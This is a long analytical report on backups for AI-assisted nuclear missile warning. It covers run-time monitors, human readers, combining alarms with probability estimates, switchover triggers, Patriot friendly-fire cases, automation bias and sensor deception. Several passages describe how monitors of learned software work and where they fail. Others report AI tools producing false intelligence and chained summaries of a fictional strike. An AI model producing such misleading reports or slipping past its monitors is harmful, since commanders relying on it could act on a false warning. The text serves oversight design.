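Robots and aircraft need a backup that can take over while they are moving. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed one such design, Simplex, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine because it performs better, while a simple, verified controller stands by. A simple monitor watches the machine and switches control before the complex controller can put it in a state from which the simple one could not recover. Engineers now call the wider family of such designs run-time assurance.

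A vehicle driving towards a wall shows how it works. At 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 5 metres a second every second, it needs v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to switch to the simple controller, which only brakes, while the vehicle is at least 42 metres from the wall. The guarantee depends only on the speed, the distance and the brakes, so nobody needs to understand why the complex controller was heading for the wall.

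Missile warning lacks the conditions for that guarantee. The vehicle's monitor can measure the distance to the wall, but a missile warning monitor has no equivalent measurement of whether an attack is under way, because that is what the two paths are trying to determine. Missile warning also has no action equivalent to braking. The simple controller can always stop the vehicle, but the simple detector is worse than the learned one at finding faint and manoeuvring missiles, so an automatic switch to the simple path might discard a correct warning.

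The two paths should therefore run side by side, with both results visible, and the simple path should not depend on a monitor to start it. Keeping both running also avoids losing time to a cold start when there may be only minutes of warning.

A monitor can still detect some faults in the learned path without knowing whether there is an attack. It can check that new data are arriving, that their time stamps are current and that the learned software has accounted for everything it received. The last check is the most valuable. Suppose the simple detector has found 40 persistent objects in the raw data. The learned software should list all 40, whether it classified them as missiles, satellites, fires or glint. If it lists only 39, the monitor can show the crew the missing object with its raw detections. The monitor cannot show whether the object is a missile, but the crew will know that it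 exists and where to look.

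## Designing a backup that people can operate in the minutes available

A crew that can see untouched sensor data still has to turn it into a warning while leaders have time to use it. No crew can do all the software's work by hand in those minutes, so the designer of a manual backup must first choose what to leave out.

### The smallest useful warning

The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses divides warning into three roles. Detection is picking out a launch from the background, discrimination is separating launches that threaten from launches that do not, and notification is telling the command posts. A manual backup has to cover all three, but it can do so crudely, by answering five questions:

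1. Is there a launch: yes, no or cannot tell?
2. Roughly how many missiles are there: one, a few or many?
3. Where did they come from?
4. Which way are they heading, and does that lead towards the territory the system protects?
5. How confident is the crew, and on what evidence?

The form needs a "cannot tell" option because the plot is empty both when there are no missiles and when the link has failed. An officer who could only answer yes or no would have to guess which was the case.

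U.S. Strategic Command has used a similar list for regional warning. Under its redacted 2004 directive, *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations*, the site that detected a launch gave a short voice report. The report covered whether there was one launch or several, the nearest country, the direction of flight, the areas at risk and the earliest time of impact. The format has no line for confidence, which suits regional warning because speed comes first there, but a backup for national warning needs one.

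The list leaves out the missile type, the exact count, the separation of warheads from decoys, and the detailed attack assessment, which estimates what the attack is aimed at. That assessment matters because a leader might respond differently to an attack on missile silos than to one on cities, but hand plotting could not supply it anyway. If an officer plots two positions 200 kilometres apart, each with a sideways error of about 10 kilometres, the heading will typically be wrong by about 4 degrees. After 9,000 kilometres, ignoring the Earth's rotation, the missile would be some 450 kilometres to one side of the predicted line, in addition to any error in the predicted range.

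### A time budget for two flights

The time budget below uses invented figures to compare a full procedure with a shortened one. It assumes that leaders need the last five minutes of the missile's flight to decide and send orders.

| Step | Full procedure | Running total | Shortened procedure | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1:00 | 1:00 | 1:00 | 1:00 |
| Detections appear on the plot | 0:30 | 1:30 | 0:15 | 1:15 |
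| Officer makes a first reading | 2:00 | 3:30 | 1:00 | 2:15 |
| Voice check with the sensor site | 1:30 | 5:00 | 0:45 | 3:00 |
| Conference | 5:00 | 10:00 | 1:30 | 4:30 |
| Time left on a 30-minute flight | | 20:00 | | 25:30 |
| Time left on a 10-minute flight | | 0:00 | | 5:30 |

If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the full procedure leaves 15 minutes more than the leaders need. The crew has time to wait for a radar report, have a second officer repeat the plot, and hold the conference again if the answers change. If the missile takes 10 minutes, it lands as the first conference ends.

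The shortened procedure fits in the minutes available only if the fallback is already running, an officer is at the plot and the line to the sensor site is open. It leaves no time to make a second plot, estimate the impact area or wait for radar. Senior officers who are not on call will miss the conference, which consists of reading out the five answers and asking for objections.

It also leaves only 30 seconds to spare. If the three human steps vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, the total has a standard deviation of about 35 seconds and the crew will overrun about one time in five. They would need about 80 seconds to spare to reduce that to one time in 100. Designers should therefore plan around the slow runs from drills rather than the average.

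Experience suggests that even these times are optimistic. On 3 June 1980, NORAD took 29 minutes from the first false display to formally report that there was no attack. The conference three days later went faster, but the officers had already seen the same fault.

If the crew cannot finish the report in time, they should send what they have. "Launch, number unknown, low confidence" is more useful at minute three than a complete report at minute seven. A conventional program can also do the plotting and arithmetic, leaving the officer to judge the result, though the backup is then no longer fully manual. Saltini and colleagues note that pre-configured software already does much of the calculation because nuclear timelines are so short.

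Some missile flights will be too short even for the manual backup, and the operating plan should identify them. Nobody should count an unfinished human check as agreement with the AI. Leaders would then know that no person had checked the warning, and could plan to rely on forces that can survive an attack and respond later.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

Some of the best public evidence on how people check a machine's classification under time pressure comes from Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

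On the night of 22 March, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed a Royal Air Force Tornado, descending to its base in Kuwait, as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. Anti-radiation missiles home in on radar transmissions. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists the checks that failed. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft because they covered such missiles from around the world. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge to identify itself, probably because its transponder had lost power without alerting the aircrew. The battery lacked the codes for another type of challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from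 the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had spent little time on recognising false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, gives the decision time as less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different parts of the engagement, but neither source explains how the time was measured. Either way, the crew had no time to make up for a missing radio link or to learn what a false track looks like.

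*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story, reports that American investigators found the crew had followed existing procedures when it fired and had not been negligent. This suggests that designers should examine the procedures themselves, since stricter compliance would not have prevented the firing.

Commanders then added a human check by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until someone had taken a second look. In April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. According to Hawley (2017) in *Patriot Wars*, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so taking the launchers off standby was enough to make the first available one fire. Hawley believes that the interceptor found no missile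 and homed in on a Navy F/A-18 instead.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Their agreement was weak evidence if the same interference had produced what they all saw.

Patriot units fired in 11 engagements and made two mistakes, an error rate of 18 per cent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from 2 to 52 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, compares the same two mistakes with some 41,000 coalition sorties, which makes them look very rare. An officer facing an alarm needs the rate per engagement, because it gives the chance that the alarm is wrong. Missile warning has a similar imbalance, since false events far outnumber real launches.

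The Board considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The Board attributed part of the friendly-fire problem to Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control. Hawley agrees but doubts that control means much without expertise. The Army's inquiry had criticised training based on "rote drills". Conditions likely to cause friendly fire were still common in a later test of improved software. Ten years after the shootdowns, DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

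### How automated advice changes people's answers

Patriot's operators showed automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output or to overlook what it does not flag. Operators make an error of commission when they accept a false track, and an error of omission when they miss a launch because the software gave no alert.

Most controlled studies of the effect come from medicine. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews them for an audience of nuclear safety specialists.

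| Study | Advice given | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised study of written cases, with clinicians in 13 US states | Accurate AI | Up 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points |
| Same study | Systematically biased AI | Down 11.3 points |
| Same study | Biased AI with explanations | Down 9.1 points |
| Randomised trial of chest-pain triage | GPT-4 | Up from 47 to 65 per cent for one patient group, and from 63 to 80 for another |
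| Heart-trace readings by resident doctors | Deliberately wrong output | Down from 57 to 48 per cent |

Stein gives no sample sizes for these studies, so the precision of the effects is hard to judge. Taken at face value, the first study suggests that advice raises average accuracy as long as it is biased in fewer than about one case in five (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20 per cent). A hospital might reasonably accept that trade-off, but average accuracy is a poor guide for missile warning, because the backup exists for the rare cases when the software is wrong.

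Explanations made no statistically significant difference to the harm from biased advice, so the transparent reasoning DIU wants from its software may do little to protect officers from a mistaken alert. Expertise helps more, but experts still make both kinds of error.

People are also poor judges of how they will behave. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine on a false automated alert did so anyway. To find out whether a warning crew would resist a mistaken AI, trainers therefore have to show the crew some mistakes and watch how it responds, rather than rely on a questionnaire. Other experiments found that teams were no better than individuals at noticing irregularities that automation failed to flag, but that people who felt personally accountable missed fewer of these irregularities and acted on fewer false alerts.

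These studies are better evidence for the direction of the effect in a command post than for its size, because doctors reading a case have richer information than an officer looking at a few points on a map and seldom have to decide within a minute.

### Taking over after hours of watching

Operators also have to stay alert through long quiet shifts. The general who asked for Hawley's review described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After more than 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concludes that people are very poor at staying vigilant over a nearly autonomous system while remaining aware enough of the wider situation to know when to step in. He writes that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect them to do this reliably.

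Evidence from aviation is consistent with this. Stein cites research in which more automation improved flying and reduced pilots' workload, but also made them less vigilant in monitoring their primary instruments. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice affected the airspeed probes, and the crew did not take the actions needed to recover the aircraft. Stein cautions against blaming automation bias alone for the accident.

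None of this shows how many seconds a warning officer would need to take over from the AI. With only ten minutes available, it is better to avoid a takeover altogether by having one officer read the sensor plot throughout the shift, whether or not the AI is working.

### Reading the sensors before seeing the AI's answer

That officer should write down a reading before seeing the AI's. Otherwise the AI's reading may shape what the officer looks for, and the two readings will agree without being independent.

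People can still change their minds after recording a reading. Stein reports that in 6 to 11 per cent of cases in controlled clinical studies, doctors changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing automated advice. But if the officer has already sent the first reading to the conference, a later change cannot erase it. Any change should go on a new line with the reason, so that others can see how the officer read the sensors before seeing the AI's output.

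The added time depends on staffing. If one officer does both jobs, the AI's answer is delayed by the minute the reading takes in the shortened budget. If two officers work at the same time, the only extra step is comparing the results. That might take 15 seconds, which is half the spare time on a 10-minute flight. The rule applies only to the reader, so the conference can receive the AI's warning immediately.

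The rule fails if the AI's alarm prompts the officer to read the plot, because the officer then already knows the AI's answer. The officer should read every persistent track that the simple detector finds, however the AI has classified it. Nearly all of those tracks are harmless, so a request to read one reveals almost nothing.

### Displays, plotting aids and a checklist

The Defense Science Board included Patriot's displays among the features that poorly matched conditions in Iraq. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list specific problems: clutter, a lack of immediate feedback and false targets that the training simulators did not include.

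The backup's display can be much plainer. It needs a fixed-scale map showing the last few minutes of raw detections. Older marks fade, so a moving object leaves a trail. The time of the latest data stays in one corner, and the whole background changes colour if the feed stops. The display should name the processing stage of the data and show no AI labels or scores.

The backup desk needs a paper map of known launch areas, a transparent overlay for measuring headings, and a stopwatch. Operators can use a printed table of distances and flight times to estimate the earliest time a missile could hit. With an up-to-date list of announced launches and falling space debris, they can explain many of the tracks.

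A checklist for the reader could fit on a card:

1. Start the stopwatch and write down the time of the first detection.
2. Check that data are still arriving. If they are not, report "cannot tell".
3. Mark at least three positions and draw the heading.
4. Write the five answers, sign the form and send it.
5. Ask the sensor site what it sees before telling it what the form says.
6. Look at the AI's assessment, and record any change of mind separately.

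The signature is there because personal accountability reduced errors in the experiments. The card also needs a way for the officer to report not trusting the display. Podvig found that the 1980 checklists lacked one. That report should lead to a definite next step, such as a call to a second sensor site.

### Staff, voice lines and authority

The backup needs a reader, a person to talk to the sensor sites, and a supervisor who sees both the human and the AI results. Filling these three posts around the clock takes 12.6 people working 40 hours a week, or about 17 if leave and training use a quarter of their time. Some of them can come from the existing crew. Swapping the reader with another crew member during the shift limits how long anyone watches a quiet screen.

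U.S. Strategic Command's directive is a good model for the voice lines. Under it, the site that detected the launch gave the first report and then handed control of the line to the Missile Warning Center. The center polled the other sites in turn, and each agreed, reported only the items that differed, or said it had nothing to report. If someone did not answer, the caller said "nothing heard" and moved on. To withdraw a false report, a site said "cancel" three times and named the launch. The center then polled the others before announcing the cancellation.

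Reporting only differences saves time but weakens the check, because every site has already heard the first answer. Sites could instead write down their own readings as soon as they see something, then read out only the first two answers when the center calls. This would take a few seconds longer per site than reporting only differences.

The directive also required an operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to release a missile warning in peacetime. This prevents an accidental release but does not help an operator who believes a false track. A better safeguard for the backup is for the supervisor to read the form back before it goes out. The F/A-18 case also suggests that preparing a message and sending it should have separate controls, each of which does the same thing in every mode.

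The supervisor needs authority to start the backup, report low confidence and withdraw a warning without permission from the people running the primary path. The standard for judging crews also affects what they report. The directive counted an operator's failure to report a qualifying launch as mission failure, whereas a false report led to a cancellation. That encourages operators to report when in doubt, which suits regional warning. But officers on a national backup should be able to answer "cannot tell" when the evidence supports that answer, without damaging their careers.

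### Is there too much data for people to read?

States are adopting learned software because people cannot keep up with modern sensors in the early stages of processing. The hypothetical sensor used earlier to compare tap points produces 500 detections a second, or 1.8 million an hour, which is too many for anyone to examine one by one.

The argument that a person could not keep up with the data is much weaker once a conventional detector has joined the detections into tracks. The Space Force's figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month is about nine an hour. If each takes a minute to read, one officer is busy for nine minutes in every hour. But some periods are busier than average, and one officer could not keep up if more sensitive satellites raised the total tenfold.

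A simple filter could then sort the tracks by heading. If headings were evenly spread and a 60-degree arc covered the protected territory, about one track in six would go to the top of the list. The filter should not delete the rest, because a missile may still be climbing almost straight up, and a glider can turn later.

A narrower task also helps most when the screen shows the most missiles. In a mass attack, the officer can mark "many" on the form without deciding whether there are 180 missiles or 220. The officer must still check by voice with the sensor site, because a fault can also fill the screen, as one did in June 1980.

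Sampling is the least convincing reply, because an officer who checks one in ten of the tracks that the AI discards has only a 10 per cent chance of seeing any particular launch among them. Sampling can't provide warning, but it is useful for maintenance because it can expose a widespread fault. If the software were putting 5 per cent of its discarded tracks in the wrong place, checking 20 a day would probably reveal the problem within three days. A manual backup for modern satellites depends on a conventional detector to do the first sorting.

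### Tired or frightened people

People may also perform worse than the software they back up. GPT-4 improved accuracy in the chest-pain trial, and Patriot's largely automatic system performed well against the missiles it was built to stop. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how a volley of drones and cruise missiles came earlier than the crew had expected and added to the strain on them. Many other problems contributed to the error, so the case does not show how much of it came from stress, but it is a reason not to assume that people under attack will be more reliable than software.

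The danger is greatest if one person's reading can cancel the model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misses one launch in 1,000 and a frightened officer misses one in 10. If the command post opens a conference only when both report a launch, it will miss about one launch in 10, 100 times as many as the model alone. If either report is enough, and their misses are independent, it will miss one in 10,000, but it will also hold more conferences over false alarms. An officer who sees no launch should therefore be able to lower the stated confidence in the AI's warning, but not delete the warning.

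When the learned software has stopped or the crew has good reason to distrust it, the remaining options are a tired officer, the conventional detector, or both together. These should be compared with each other, not with the software's normal accuracy. A command can find out which is best by testing crews at the end of a night shift on the same recorded data it gives the detector. If adding the officer's reading makes the result worse than the detector's alone, the backup should rely on the detector and a call to the sensor site, and the officer should check only that the data are current and the report is readable.

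## Deciding what to do when the paths disagree or one fails

A command post that runs learned software, a simple detector and a human reader side by side will sometimes get different answers from them. No default is safe, because staying silent could mean missing a real attack, while raising an alarm could provoke one. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) name two outcomes to avoid, a president failing to launch when the warning is real and an irretrievable strike on a false warning.

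### Reporting, protecting and retaliating

The decision is easier if a command separates the three things an alarm can lead to, because a mistake does far more harm in some than in others.

An alarm on one path should be enough for officers to report a possible launch to other command posts, because reporting takes them a few minutes and they can withdraw the report.

**Protecting forces** means taking steps such as starting bomber engines. Most are reversible, but an opponent may see them and respond. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts of June 1980 partly because many steps remained before an attack, and senior leaders controlled all of them.

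**Retaliating** needs the most evidence, because nobody can recall a missile.

A simple formula shows how much the evidence should differ. Let *F* be the harm an action does when there is no attack, *M* the harm it prevents when there is one, and *p* the probability of an attack. The action is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

If starting the engines prevents 10,000 times as much harm as it causes, a probability of an attack above 0.01 per cent justifies it. If a mistaken retaliation does 100 times as much harm as a justified one prevents, the probability must exceed 99 per cent. Both ratios are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, but with any plausible ratios, retaliation would need much stronger evidence than starting the engines.

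Waiting for that evidence leaves leaders less time to decide. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, distinguish launch on warning, which requires a signal from either satellites or radars, from launch under attack, which requires both. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the most likely decision time for American leaders facing land-based missiles as about 20 minutes under launch on warning and 15 under launch under attack. For submarine-launched missiles, the times are about three minutes and effectively zero. Marsh, in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, found that accidental war was not very probable under launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning.

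Falcone and colleagues would ease the time pressure with a policy called "decide under attack", which former NORAD commander James Winnefeld first proposed. The president could give a delayed order that forces would carry out even if the president died or lost communications. Better evidence might arrive during the delay, and the president could cancel the order if the warning proved false. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* explains that a missile track does not show that a warhead is nuclear, but sensors that detect nuclear explosions can establish whether it is.

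Under the proposal, the order takes effect unless someone cancels it, so a false alarm followed by a communications failure could lead to a launch. Falcone and colleagues concede this risk but expect the delay and alternative communications to reduce it. A command that adopted the policy would need a fallback path that could carry a cancellation as reliably as a warning.

Hart and Goldwater also recommended separating responsibility for judging whether an attack is under way from responsibility for responding to it. They admitted that there had been little formal study of the question, but the advice is sensible because a commander whose bombers are at risk has a reason to read doubtful data as an attack.

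### Either path or both

The simplest rules for combining two paths are to raise an alarm when either one does, or only when both do. Suppose each path detects 99 per cent of attacks, gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and errs independently of the other.

| Rule | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One path alone | 1% | 1 day in 1,000 |
| Either path alarms | 0.01% | About 1 day in 500 |
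| Both must alarm | About 2% | 1 day in a million |

A command can set different rules for different steps. It can report and open a conference when either path alarms, and require alarms from both before any step it cannot reverse.

The second rule must also cover the case where one path is out of service. If officers still wait for both, they will miss every attack. If they accept the remaining path alone, an equipment failure will have lowered the amount of evidence needed for retaliation. They should replace the missing path with another source, such as a voice report from a radar site.

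In the model that Barrett and colleagues use, American warning escalates in similar steps. A warning from one sensor system leads to a missile display conference, confirmation from a second leads to a threat assessment conference, and a high-confidence assessment leads to a missile attack conference. But in practice, at least three of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and early 1980 began without confirmation from a second sensor.

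### How likely is an attack after an alarm?

Even if a path gives a false alarm only once in 1,000 days, most of its alarms may be false, because attacks are much rarer than that. To calculate the probability that an alarm is real, analysts need a prior, which is the probability they would assign to an attack before seeing the alarm. Suppose the prior is one in a million on any given day.

Over a billion such days there would be 1,000 attacks. One path would detect 990 of them and give about a million false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is therefore

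990 / (990 + 1,000,000) ≈ 0.1%

An alarm from both paths is much stronger evidence of an attack than an alarm from one. The paths would agree on 980 real attacks and, if their errors are independent, on 1,000 false ones, so the chance that a joint alarm is real is about 50 per cent. If a tenth of each path's false alarms instead have a cause that sets off both, the paths would agree on roughly 101,000 false attacks, and that chance falls to about 1 per cent.

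These results depend on several assumptions:

- There is at most one attack a day, and both paths have the chance to detect it.
- The paths miss attacks independently of each other.
- Apart from the shared tenth, their false alarms are independent.
- An alarm is a warning that survives the routine removal of false tracks.
- Two alarms agree if they occur on the same day.

"Independent" here means conditionally independent. The University of Illinois' *Data Reliability* introduces the idea with two burglar alarms, which tend to sound together because a burglar sets off both. The calculation requires the alarms to be independent both when there is a burglar and when there isn't.

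The assumption about timing is the crudest. Suppose instead that two alarms count as agreeing only if they come within ten minutes of each other. Independent false alarms would then coincide 72 times less often, and the chance that a joint alarm is real would rise from 50 to about 99 per cent. With the shared cause, that chance would stay near 1 per cent, because a shared fault can set off both paths at the same moment. Close timing is therefore strong evidence only if officers have good reason to think that the paths share very few causes of false alarms.

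If the second path raises no alarm, that is also evidence. If the path is working and would detect 99 per cent of attacks, the lack of an alarm lowers the chance of an attack from 0.1 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. If the missile is faint and the path's simple detector would see only half of such launches, the chance falls only to 0.05 per cent. If the path has stopped working, the lack of an alarm does not change the estimate.

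These percentages should not appear on a warning display. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* notes that such estimates may rest on very little evidence, which makes them imprecise. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) adds that messages that are not fully independent remain open to systematic error. The calculation is more useful for choosing rules in advance than for judging a particular alarm.

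### What a crisis changes

In a crisis, the probability of an attack is higher even before an alarm sounds. The table compares the prior used so far with an invented crisis prior of one in 1,000 per day.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, calm | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, second path not yet heard from | 0.1% | 50% |
| One alarm, second path working but silent | 0.001% | 1% |
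| Two alarms, errors independent | 50% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared | 1% | 91% |

The crisis column probably overstates the chance of an attack after one alarm because it keeps the false-alarm rate unchanged. In a crisis, opponents move forces and hold exercises, and crews get tired, all of which can cause more false alarms. If false alarms became ten times as common, that chance would be about 9 per cent instead of 50.

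According to the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD once gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of them were enough for high confidence. This let tension count directly as evidence. In a crisis, intelligence already pointed to an attack, so one false alarm from a satellite or radar could produce high confidence. Blair saw this danger, and the table supports his concern, since one alarm at the crisis prior leaves the odds of a real attack about even. Intelligence should affect how seriously officers take an alarm, but it should not replace the second sensor.

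AI can distort the intelligence that officers use to judge an alarm, as well as the alarm itself. Truthout's *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* relays a CNN report about an American analyst who used AI in the spring of 2026 to work out what a Chinese ship was carrying. The analyst's report wrongly claimed that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapon, and US forces deployed aircraft and prepared to board the ship before anyone found the error. The claim that this "almost started a war" comes from one unnamed source. Still, the case shows how a false report could make leaders readier to believe a false alarm. If the same software prepares the intelligence summary and interprets the sensors, officers should not treat the two as independent evidence.

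### When to stop relying on the learned path

Both paths run all the time, so switchover only has to change which one the crew rely on for their main report. The other stays on screen with a warning label. The table shows one possible scheme.

| Trigger | How it misfires | Who orders the change | What the crew report | When to switch back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost data | A delayed feed looks like a dead one | Automatic | The time of the last good data | After 30 minutes of complete data |
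| Failed self-check | The check is faulty, or someone is running a test | Automatic | Learned path running but unverified | After engineers explain the failure |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Staff have recalibrated a sensor | Supervisor | Track present, classification unreliable | After tests on similar inputs |
| Conflict with the simple detector | The simple detector misses a faint missile or follows glint | Supervisor, for that track only | Both answers | After a third source settles the conflict |
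| Operator distrust | A tired officer rejects a correct warning | Supervisor, at any officer's request | Crew do not trust the path, and why | After a second officer checks the reason |

Automatic switchover suits a dead feed because nobody has to judge whether an attack is under way. Hart and Goldwater list similar software that NORAD was working on in 1980, due in June 1981, which would move warning processing to a second computer if the first failed. This would help if the first computer stopped, but not if it kept running and sent wrong numbers.

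An automatic change can also confuse the people who have to take over. On Air France Flight 447, the flight control system rejected conflicting speed readings, disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode with fewer protections. The Flight Safety Foundation describes all of this as working as designed. But the crew did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for handling it, according to the French investigators' *Final Report* (BEA, 2012). A warning display should therefore show the reason for a switchover and the checklist to use.

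The trigger for unfamiliar inputs is the hardest to set. Falcone and colleagues warn that a model trained too heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. The trigger could correctly flag such a missile as unfamiliar just when the warning matters most, so it should lower trust in the classification but leave the track on the screen. The trigger may also fail to fire if the model treats the new missile as similar to something harmless, so the simple detector has to keep running whatever the trigger shows.

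Operators can trust the software too much or too little. Attacks are so rare that a system reporting "no attack" is almost always right, and Falcone and colleagues argue that this makes the system seem more accurate than it is. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Because of this risk, an officer who distrusts a warning should change its label but leave the warning in place.

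If each of the five triggers misfired on one day in 100, independently of the others, at least one would misfire on about one day in 20. A crew that often saw harmless switchovers might stop taking them seriously, so supervisors should record every switchover and engineers should adjust the triggers that misfire most often.

Switching away from the learned path should be easier than switching back. The supervisor can order the switch away without anyone else's agreement, but switching back should require a second person to agree and should never happen during an open conference. Engineers should look for the fault on separate equipment, because when NORAD looked for one on live lines in June 1980, it alarmed the bomber crews a second time.

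### Reporting a disagreement

Combining conflicting answers into one score hides the information that commanders need. If the learned path gives a 90 per cent chance of an attack and the simple detector gives none, an average of 45 per cent describes neither. The crew should report the two results separately, with the sensor behind each, whether the silent path is working, and when more evidence will arrive. For example:

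*Learned path reports six missiles from satellite data. Simple detector, same satellite, reports none. It is working but may miss missiles this faint. Radar should see them at 14:09.*

"Low confidence" can mean that an attack is unlikely or that the equipment is too unreliable to tell, and the crew should also keep these two meanings apart. A commander who took a report of unreliable equipment to mean that an attack was unlikely might dismiss a real one.

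Richter and Tom suggest that using fused data only to advise or support a nuclear decision would be a sign that operators also check separate sensor assessments. A command post can apply the same principle by placing the fused result below the individual reports.

Every report also needs to show where it came from. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to propose a response. The officer receives three consistent documents about one invented event. A source label that stays with the data at every step would show that all three came from the same source.

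### Deception and jamming

Using different software on each path gives little protection if an opponent interferes with a sensor that both paths use. Falcone and colleagues write that deception can aim to hide real missiles or to create the appearance of missiles that are not there. They expect hiding mainly from a nuclear rival preparing an attack, and false missiles mainly from a weaker state or a terrorist group hoping to provoke a war between others. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on motive, and a command should prepare for both kinds of deception from any opponent.

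Two paths that receive the same false data will probably agree, so officers should count their agreement as one report until a different kind of sensor confirms it. The probability calculation is also least reliable for shared false alarms because it assumes they occur at a fixed daily rate, but an opponent chooses when to interfere and is more likely to do so in a crisis.

Jamming or sabotage can cause an outage as well as false data. According to Blair's account, NORAD took this threat so seriously that in a nuclear crisis it would treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. An attacker does have good reason to blind the defender first, but sensors also fail by accident. Suppose a sensor is out on half of attack days and on one ordinary day in 100. With the crisis prior of 0.1 per cent, an outage raises the chance of an attack to about 5 per cent, whereas an alarm raises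 it to 50 per cent. An outage can justify calling other sites and perhaps protecting forces, but it should never count as one of the two confirmations needed for retaliation.

Barrett and colleagues quote a Russian study as saying that, in a crisis, Russian doctrine allows leaders to consider a first strike after an attack on key parts of their warning system. An accidental failure in Russia's system that looked like sabotage could therefore also be dangerous, even if no missile appeared on any screen.

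### An AI that argues against the attack

*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) proposes an AI that would look for evidence that a warning is false and present the case that no attack is under way. Sankaran would train it on past false alarms and warning failures. People under pressure can settle on the first explanation they see, and a system that offered other explanations might give them a reason to wait.

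He takes his model from two officers who showed restraint in 1983, one of them Petrov. Petrov doubted the alert partly because it showed so few missiles, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) adds that the warning system was new and relatively untested. A printed checklist could prompt an officer to consider both the number of missiles and how well tested the system is.

The other is Leonard Perroots, an American general who advised against raising readiness during a NATO exercise although parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert. His case fits the proposal less well because the signs of Soviet alert were real, and a presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". An AI that had argued the signs were false would have been wrong, even though restraint turned out well.

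Training the AI is a more serious problem because public records contain only a handful of serious false alarms and no nuclear missile attack on a country with such a warning system. Developers could simulate attacks, but the AI would then learn to recognise their simulations.

An adviser that always argues for the same conclusion also provides little evidence. Suppose officers start with a 50 per cent chance of an attack, and the AI produces a convincing innocent explanation for 95 per cent of false alarms and 90 per cent of real attacks. Hearing such an explanation should lower their estimate only to about 49 per cent. If the AI could produce one for only 10 per cent of real attacks, the estimate should fall to about 10 per cent. The AI's value therefore depends on how often it fails to explain away a real attack, and nobody can measure that directly.

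Research on group decisions gives the idea some support. According to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people assigned to play devil's advocate can struggle to argue for views they do not hold, and an earlier experiment found that a language model in that role could improve decisions under certain conditions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior participant felt less isolated when an AI also disagreed with the group. Participants described the AI's effect on the outcome as subtle, and one questioned whether it was worth the effort.

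AI has produced better results as a discussion facilitator. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 26 of 46 groups reached the correct decision with a language model facilitating, compared with 15 of 46 without one, a medium-sized effect. None of these experiments reproduced the stakes of a missile warning or the few minutes available to respond to one.

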